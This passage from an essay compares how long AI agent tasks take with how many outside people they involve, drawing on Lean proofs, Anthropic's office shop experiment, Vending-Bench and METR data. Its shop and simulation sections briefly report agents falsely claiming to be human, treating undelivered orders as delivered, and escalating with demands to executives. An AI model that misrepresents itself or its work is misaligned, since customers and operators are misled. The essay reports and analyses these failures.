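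Narrow work of this kind can replace a great deal of human labour. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq into Lean with about two days of human effort, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook estimates that checking a 166-page mathematical paper in Lean, which OpenAI did in 17 hours, would take 132,800 hours of human labour, or about 66 years at METR's 167 hours a month. His estimate is rough, since he simply assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook. But even if it is a hundred times too high, OpenAI replaced about eight months of work.

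### Shops and simulated businesses

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, its tools included notes, web search, control over prices and Anthropic's Slack for talking to customers.

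The shop lost money at first. Anthropic recounts that employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that Claudius once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model for a second phase and added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve strategies. The Decoder reports that discounts then fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half and the shop became profitable, but that the agents' autonomy still had deep flaws. Because the model and the management changed together, the improvement doesn't show that an agent needs a hierarchy to run a shop.

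A longer horizon widens the scope of running the shop, but mostly early on. Claudius's instructions allowed for about 10 of each product in the machine and about 30 in storage. If customers buy five of each a day, a full stock lasts eight days. The agent needs to deal only with customers for the first week, and after that it also needs a wholesaler. A second month would mostly mean more dealings with the same kinds of people.

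Simulations allow longer runs. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email and sending a sub-agent to fill the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run. The model's shortest run broke down after about 18 simulated days. The agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so the sub-agent had nothing to put in the machine. The agent then looked for a support team that did not exist, emailed demands for help from executives and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the agent protested by email.

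The agent only had to wait for the delivery. Because it was failing, it contacted far more people than the task required, so counting its contacts would overestimate how much engagement with the world the task needed.

*AutoVend* (2026) lists several successors. Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and a related version has several agents compete, each running one machine. Other simulations cover a supermarket, a single online store, or up to four stores with a shared warehouse. *AutoVend* examines how performance changes both over time and with the scale of the business. This design is better at separating horizon from scope, because a business can have more sites without running for longer.

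The outsiders in a simulation are usually programs that can do only what the designers allow for. The designers of a vending simulation might well include late deliveries and price changes, but would probably not think of a customer who wants tungsten cubes. A simulated year may therefore demand less world engagement than a month in a real office.

### Freelance jobs and personal agents

The freelance programming jobs in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark have known prices, which offer another way to compare longer tasks with shorter ones. METR reports that a job's price had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at it. This surprised METR, because price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

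If the more expensive jobs required a breadth that the model lacked, it should have failed at them more often. But the benchmark scores the finished code and leaves out most of the client dealings, which may be what makes a large freelance job broad. The model is also old by now.

Personal agents, which browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's accounts, often combine short tasks with wide scope. An agent moving a dinner for six to another evening has to deal with a restaurant and five guests, but it may finish within an hour. If a user leaves the same accounts connected for every task, the agent's recorded access will not vary with task length, even if the longer tasks needed more access.

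### Length and scope side by side

The table puts the proofs first, in order of calendar time, followed by the tasks that involve other people.

| Task | Calendar time | Human labour | Outsiders the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking OpenAI's 166-page paper | 17 hours | About 66 years, by Cook's rough estimate | None |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | 3 days | Unknown | None |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 11 days | Years | None |
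| Proofs for 123 libraries | A few weeks | Probably years | None for the proofs, maintainers for the fixes |
| Moving a dinner | An hour | Under an hour | A restaurant and five guests |
| Office shop, first phase | About a month | No estimate | Customers and wholesalers |
| Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated year | No estimate | Simulated suppliers and customers |

The proofs take from 17 hours to a few weeks, and the longer ones don't bring in any outsiders. The dinner takes an hour and involves six parties. In these cases the kind of outcome predicts scope much better than length does, whether measured in calendar time or labour. This is strong evidence that some tasks that would take a person years don't need wide scope. It is weaker evidence about typical tasks, because companies chose which proofs to announce.

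The table contains little evidence about long *calendar* time, which is what Jaques measured. Every real run in it lasted less than three months, and only the simulated business lasts as long as a year. The real runs would therefore all fall in Stratum I, where the data on human jobs were also the most scattered. In Jaques's theory, the large differences in breadth appear between jobs with time-spans of months and those with time-spans of many years.

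### Messy tasks and differences between domains

METR's tests cover many more tasks. METR notes that agents did worse on the tasks its researchers had rated as messier, and these also tended to be the longer ones. Part of the fall in success on longer tasks may therefore come from messiness rather than length. That would help explain how agents can replace years of labour on a formal proof and still fail at a messy task that takes a person a day.

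The ratings don't isolate world engagement. To test the link with scope, a researcher would have to analyze the features that concern other people and changing surroundings separately from the rest.

In follow-up work, agents' results dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be hard for a colleague to use. An agent that must also satisfy the colleague has a slightly wider task, though the task takes about the same time.

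A main contributor to METR's original paper points out in a piece for METR that most tasks that take people months require collaboration, whereas METR's tasks do not. If so, the longest tasks in METR's collection are unusually narrow for their length. Applying the results to ordinary projects of several months would require assuming that agents collaborate as well as they code.

In METR's comparison of domains, the large differences in time horizon don't closely follow scope. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, but far shorter ones in computer use. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of failures on that computer-use benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks, a problem unrelated to scope. Inaccurate clicking can't be the full explanation, since horizons were also short on WebArena, the other computer-use benchmark,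 where agents could read the underlying structure of a web page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, a task that involves hardly anyone else.

Self-driving was the only domain in the comparison for which METR used real-world results, and it was the slowest to improve. Performance doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every three months on a set of competition mathematics problems. Drivers must constantly respond to strangers, so the result is consistent with the idea that world engagement holds agents back. But driving also demands fast perception and very high reliability, and a single domain can't show which of these mattered most. These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, and current models have much longer horizons in at least some of the domains.

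### How benchmarks and products select tasks

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and that a program can score, such as proofs, code and questions with a known answer. These tasks are mostly narrow. METR adds that developers can also use them for training, by letting a model attempt them repeatedly and rewarding success. The preference therefore affects both what researchers measure and what agents learn to do well. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

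Benchmarks that include only automatically scorable tasks can overrepresent narrow tasks, which don't depend on other people. Suppose that 20 of every 100 long tasks are narrow. If a benchmark designer can automatically score 90% of the narrow tasks but only 10% of the others, the benchmark will contain 18 narrow tasks and 8 others. About 69% of its long tasks will be narrow, compared with 20% of all long tasks.

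Published results are also biased toward successes, because companies rarely announce the problems their systems failed to solve. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from a large batch of AI proofs that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, and he assumed the company had tried it. This bias makes agents look better at long, narrow work than they are, but the successful proofs are still narrow.

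Products tend to favor the opposite combination of short tasks and wide scope. People want help with their own email, calendars and purchases, so companies that sell personal agents connect the agents to users' accounts, and many of the errands are short. A researcher who pooled long benchmark tasks with short errands from products would find that longer tasks had narrower scope. That result would come from how the tasks were collected, and it could appear even if longer tasks needed wider scope within each kind of work.
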